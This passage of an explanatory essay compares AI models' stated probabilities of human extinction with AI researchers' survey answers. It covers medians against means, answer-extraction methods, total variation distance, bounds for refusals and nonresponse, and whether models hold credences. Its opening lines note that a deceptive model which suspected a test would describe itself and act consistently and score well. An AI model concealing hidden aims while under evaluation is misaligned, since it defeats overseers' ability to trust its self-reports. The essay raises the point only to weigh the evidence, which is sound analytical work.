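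That is a reason to give newer models' self-descriptions more weight on matters the investigations covered, such as whether a model will admit to skipping a step. It is much weaker evidence about hidden aims, because a deceptive model that suspected a test would also act as it had described itself, and so would also score well.

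## What is compared when model answers are set beside an expert survey?

Whether models give higher or lower risk estimates than experts depends on whether medians or means are compared. The median estimate among the models in Kauk's study was 10%, twice the surveyed researchers' median of 5%, but the models' mean was 10.2%, below the researchers' 16.2%. The researchers' mean is higher because a minority of them gave very high estimates, which none of the models did. Medians are better for comparing a typical model with a typical researcher.

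That comparison at least uses stated numbers on both sides. The other methods produce different kinds of results, some of which have no human counterpart.

| Method | What it yields | What it discards | What it may fairly be set against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | A reply in words, with or without a number | Nothing at first, but whoever codes the replies drops most of the wording | People's replies to the same open question, coded by the same rules |
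| Forced choice | How often models pick each option | Any wish to abstain, and all differences within an option | The shares of people who picked each option from the same list |
| Stated probability | One number per reply | Most of the doubts about that number | The numbers that individual people gave for the same question |
| Token probabilities | The chance of each next token at one point in one text | Every token the researcher didn't list | For a base model, how often people write each continuation; for a chat model, nothing obvious |
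| Simulated expert | A prediction of what such an expert would answer | The model's own answer, if it has one | The answers of real experts who fit the description |

The fourth row causes the most trouble. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a token probability of 30%, and 30% of the people in a poll said yes. The first figure is the chance that one system writes "Yes", and the second is the share of people who gave that answer. They would be comparable if the researcher had asked the model to answer as a randomly chosen member of the public, but then the model would be predicting the poll rather than giving its own view.

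### Whose disagreement?

Survey answers vary mainly because people disagree. Model answers can vary because models differ, because one model gives different numbers in different runs, or because several tokens are likely at the same point in a reply. A single answer can also contain a spread if the model states an interval around its estimate, as Kauk's prompt required.

Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points among the researchers and 4.6 among the models, and concludes that the researchers' answers varied five times as much. But each researcher answered once, whereas each model's figure is an average over five runs, which removes most of the run-to-run noise. We can estimate what the models' spread would have been with one run each. Stable differences account for 54% of the variance V in single replies, and averaging five runs divides the other 46% by five:

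0.54V + 0.46V/5 = 4.6²

This gives V = 33.5, or a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

| What varies | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single answers from different researchers | 23.0 |
| Single replies from different models | About 5.8 |
| Five-run averages from different models | 4.6 |
| Repeated replies from the same model | About 3.9 |

The two estimates are rough because the 54% comes from all the reasoning settings, while the 4.6 points come mostly from the default ones. On the fairer comparison, the researchers' answers vary about four times as much as the models', rather than five times.

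It is less clear what the models' agreement means, because the 241 models come from only 33 developers, and a developer that sells six versions of a model is counted six times. Kauk's regressions adjust for this, but the test comparing the spread of model answers with the spread of expert answers treats every model as a separate respondent.

The models' answers may also vary less because each one summarizes many people's opinions, and averages of many opinions vary less than the opinions themselves. If each model reported the average answer of 25 researchers drawn at random, those averages would have a standard deviation of 23/√25, or 4.6 points, the same as for the models' answers. The models can't literally be doing this, because the averages would center on 16.2% and the models' answers center on 10.2%. Kauk similarly writes that the models' position plausibly reflects an average of what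 people have written, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

### Comparing whole distributions

A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a question's possible answers with the distribution of answers in a population. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. One of its motivating examples was an earlier finding that Anthropic's models produced statements that AI was not an existential threat to humanity.

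"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tests nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it takes the token probabilities of the option letters, leaves out the refusal option, rescales the rest and compares the result with the shares of people who chose each option. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the further the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", the model scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If it puts all its probability on "not at all", it scores 0.

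On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues also compared 60 demographic groups with the general public, and every group matched it more closely than any model did. Post-training often made the match worse. For example, OpenAI's small base model ada scored 0.82 against the answers of political moderates, while the much more capable assistant model text-davinci-003 scored 0.71.

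Part of that gap comes from comparing a model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 99%. Real groups are almost never that united, so a model can identify a group's majority view correctly and still score badly. This is roughly what happened with text-davinci-003, whose answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. When refusal was an answer option, the models rarely chose it, with rates as low as 1–2%. Santurkar and colleagues say they don't regard models as having opinions of their own.

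The result left open whether the models lacked information about public opinion or the researchers read it from the wrong kind of output. Those models are long obsolete, but the question still matters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, began by telling models the exact bias of a coin and asking for a flip. The token probabilities of heads and tails were far from that bias. The results were much closer when the models stated the probabilities or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

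They then had models estimate how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so a lower distance means a closer match. Suppose people split 50/30/20 over three options. A model that puts 99% on the first option and 1% on the second has a distance of 0.49, even though it picked the most popular answer. Someone who knows nothing and assigns a third to each option has a distance of 0.17. The same happened with GPT-4.

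| Source of the estimate | Average distance from the human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, 30 simulated answers in a row | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess or much better than one, depending only on how the researchers extracted its answer. On the two sets of questions that people also tried, GPT-4's stated percentages had a distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for human guessers. Meister and colleagues are unimpressed, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also describes token probabilities as usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

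Ahnert and colleagues compared eight extraction methods using 32 million simulated answers. Making the model pick one option from the list worked best for predicting how a particular person voted, while having it state a percentage for every option worked best overall for matching the distribution of votes within a group. Compared with first-token probabilities, stated percentages reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 for Germany's 2017 election and 0.30 for its 2025 election, but by only 0.03 for the 2016 American election, which could be chance.

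The two targets differ because some people don't vote as their other traits would suggest. A strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump was among the hardest cases in the American data. A model that gives the likeliest answer for each person will get most people right but miss nearly all the exceptions, which makes the group look more united than it is.

For the extinction question, someone could ask a model what share of the surveyed researchers answered 0%, what share answered between 0% and 10%, and so on. It would be fair to compare the resulting distribution with the researchers' 23 points. The comparison would test whether the model can describe expert disagreement, but it wouldn't measure the model's own credence. Many readers would find a description of that disagreement more useful than the model's own estimate.

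### Refusals as missing data

All these comparisons leave out the models that didn't answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 models give a number, with a mean of 10%, and 40 refuse. If the 40 would all have said 0%, the mean for the whole hundred is 6%. If they would all have said 100%, it is 46%. In general, if a share r of those asked respond with a mean of m, the mean for everyone lies between

r × m and r × m + (1 − r)

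These bounds assume nothing about the missing answers except that they are probabilities.

| Who was asked | Share missing | Mean of the answers | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented models | 40% | 10% | 6% | 46% |
| Kauk's models, counting only possible refusals | 1.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Kauk's models, counting every failed call | 3.3% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
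| AI researchers, general wording | 85% | 16.2% | 2.4% | 87.4% |

(The rows for Kauk's models apply the share of failed calls to the mean across models, so they are approximate.)

Refusals could therefore hardly have changed Kauk's result. Surprisingly, the last row shows that missing answers are a far bigger problem in the human survey used as the benchmark than in the model answers, even though people worry about models refusing.

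If the people who didn't respond would have averaged between 5% and 25%, the mean for all the researchers would be between about 7% and 24%. This milder assumption narrows the range considerably and rules out the implausible mean of 87%. But the range still includes the models' mean of 10.2%, so the survey can't show whether AI researchers give higher estimates on average than the models do.

### Why researchers don't answer

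Grace and colleagues found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and received 2,778 responses. They offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. Low response rates are normal for this kind of work. Field, for example, emailed 1,090 AI experts and heard from 111, or 10%.

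Grace and colleagues used public data to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, whose respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in academia. These findings fit a remark by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Mitchell, who ignored the 2023 invitation, says such surveys are more likely to reach people without much email to answer or people keen to have their voices heard.

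The shortage of industry researchers probably matters little, since respondents in industry and academia both had a median of 5%. Having too many respondents who worry about AI would matter more, since those who had thought a lot about the question had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. But only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong interest in the subject didn't dominate the survey.

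Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. The general extinction question, which Kauk used, doesn't require that assumption. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

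If skeptics like these don't respond, the survey overstates the average researcher's concern. There is little direct evidence on this. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey about when human-level AI would arrive. One invited speaker replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The organizers then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for answers and got three. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. The organizers had feared the opposite, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

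Comparing the survey's 15% response rate with Kauk's 97% would also be misleading, because most of the missing researchers never saw the extinction question, whereas a model always receives the question before it refuses. The closer human equivalent is the share of people who answered a question once they saw it. That averaged 96% across the survey's questions, almost the same as for the models. Someone like Dietterich, who looked and left, may count in neither figure. Grace and colleagues also removed non-numerical answers unless the meaning was clear, and recorded "<20" as 20, which turns an upper limit into an estimate.

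### Does a refusing model have a number at all?

The bounds assume that everyone who gave no estimate has one. That is reasonable for Dietterich, since a person can object to a question and still have a degree of belief about its subject. A model that refuses might also have a stable estimate that its training prevents it from stating, or it might have no estimate until a prompt elicits one.

In the second case, the 40 silent models in the example don't count as missing data. They have no estimate, so they don't belong in the average, just as people without children don't belong in an average of the age of respondents' eldest child. The mean of 10% would already cover every model that has a number, and the range from 6% to 46% would be meaningless because it assumes the silent models have estimates too.

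Researchers can look for a hidden estimate by getting the model to answer in several other ways and checking whether the answers fit together. Suppose a model refuses an open question about the chance of extinction but writes "8%" when the format requires a number. It also rates extinction as more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 7 red balls in a hundred, and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 9. The model behaves as if it already had an estimate when it refused. If it instead gives 2%, 15% and 40% in three formats, there was no stable estimate behind the refusal.

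Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turns this idea into a general test, which infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Smolin finds that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that their outputs generally become more predictable in this way as capability rises. However, an earlier paper, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), reports that models were confident when given evidence that fit the question, but that their confidence departed from what Bayesian theory requires of a belief. Smolin's result makes it more plausible that a capable model has an estimate when it refuses to give one, although a model could have stable beliefs about many subjects and none about extinction.

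### Keeling and Street's objections

A probability that a model gives readily may still not reflect a credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street examine three ways of measuring credences: stated confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities. They conclude that even if models have credences, the ones researchers attribute to them may generally be false.

Keeling and Street object to relying on a model's stated confidence because software draws each reply at random from many possible replies. If a model writes "10%" in one run and might write "5%" in the next, whether either figure matches its credence is partly luck. One obvious remedy is to ask many times and see where the answers cluster. Keeling and Street accept that this may work for people, whose reports tend to fall near their credence even though no single report is reliable.

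Repeated sampling is less convincing for models, even with standard settings, because nobody has identified a mechanism by which the distribution of a model's replies would reflect its credence. The replies might cluster around 10% because the model has a credence of 10%, or because "10%" is a common answer to such questions.

Keeling and Street's strongest case is against token probabilities, because a credence attaches to a claim, while a token probability attaches to a piece of text. Connecting them requires a rule, which they call a bridge principle. The usual formula leaves out words like "probably", even if it counts synonyms of "yes" and "no", and any repaired rule would still face the problem of wording. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Anyone who uses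 a single wording has to explain why it is the right one. Keeling and Street argue that averaging over many wordings needs its own justification too, since nothing guarantees that the average is the credence.

Human surveys fail this standard too, but unstable answers are stronger evidence against models having credences than against people having them. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. We don't conclude from this that the researchers have no beliefs about automation, because we have other grounds for thinking that people have credences, including how they plan, insure themselves and bet. For models,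 the answers to prompts are most of the evidence.

A second reply is to make a weaker claim. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean a real internal state that explains what the model does. Smolin's test checks only whether a degree of belief is a useful summary of behavior, and a model could pass it without having that internal state. Kauk's claim is weaker still. He writes that "model outputs are not beliefs" and presents the 10% as the stated position of current systems. The philosophical objections don't apply to that claim, though they do apply to anyone who concludes from the result that AI believes it has a 10% chance of wiping us out.

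### What to report

A comparison between models and experts should give readers enough to work out which quantities it compares. Five things matter most:

- **The exact wording,** including any system prompt and the answer format.
- **The response rate on both sides,** with refusals, hedges and technical failures counted separately, and the range in which the full mean could lie.
- **Results from at least two formats,** such as a stated probability and a series of urn comparisons. If they disagree, the answer belongs partly to the format.
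- **The discarded probability,** wherever the figures come from token probabilities.
- **Repeat runs,** with the number of runs, the sampling settings, and separate figures for the spread between runs and the spread between models.

Kauk published the full prompt, the failures by type and the reliability of repeated runs, and used no token probabilities, but did not test a second question format. The same 241 models might also average 10% when asked to compare the chance of extinction with drawing balls from an urn, or they might average 3%. Testing this would cost about a cent per call.
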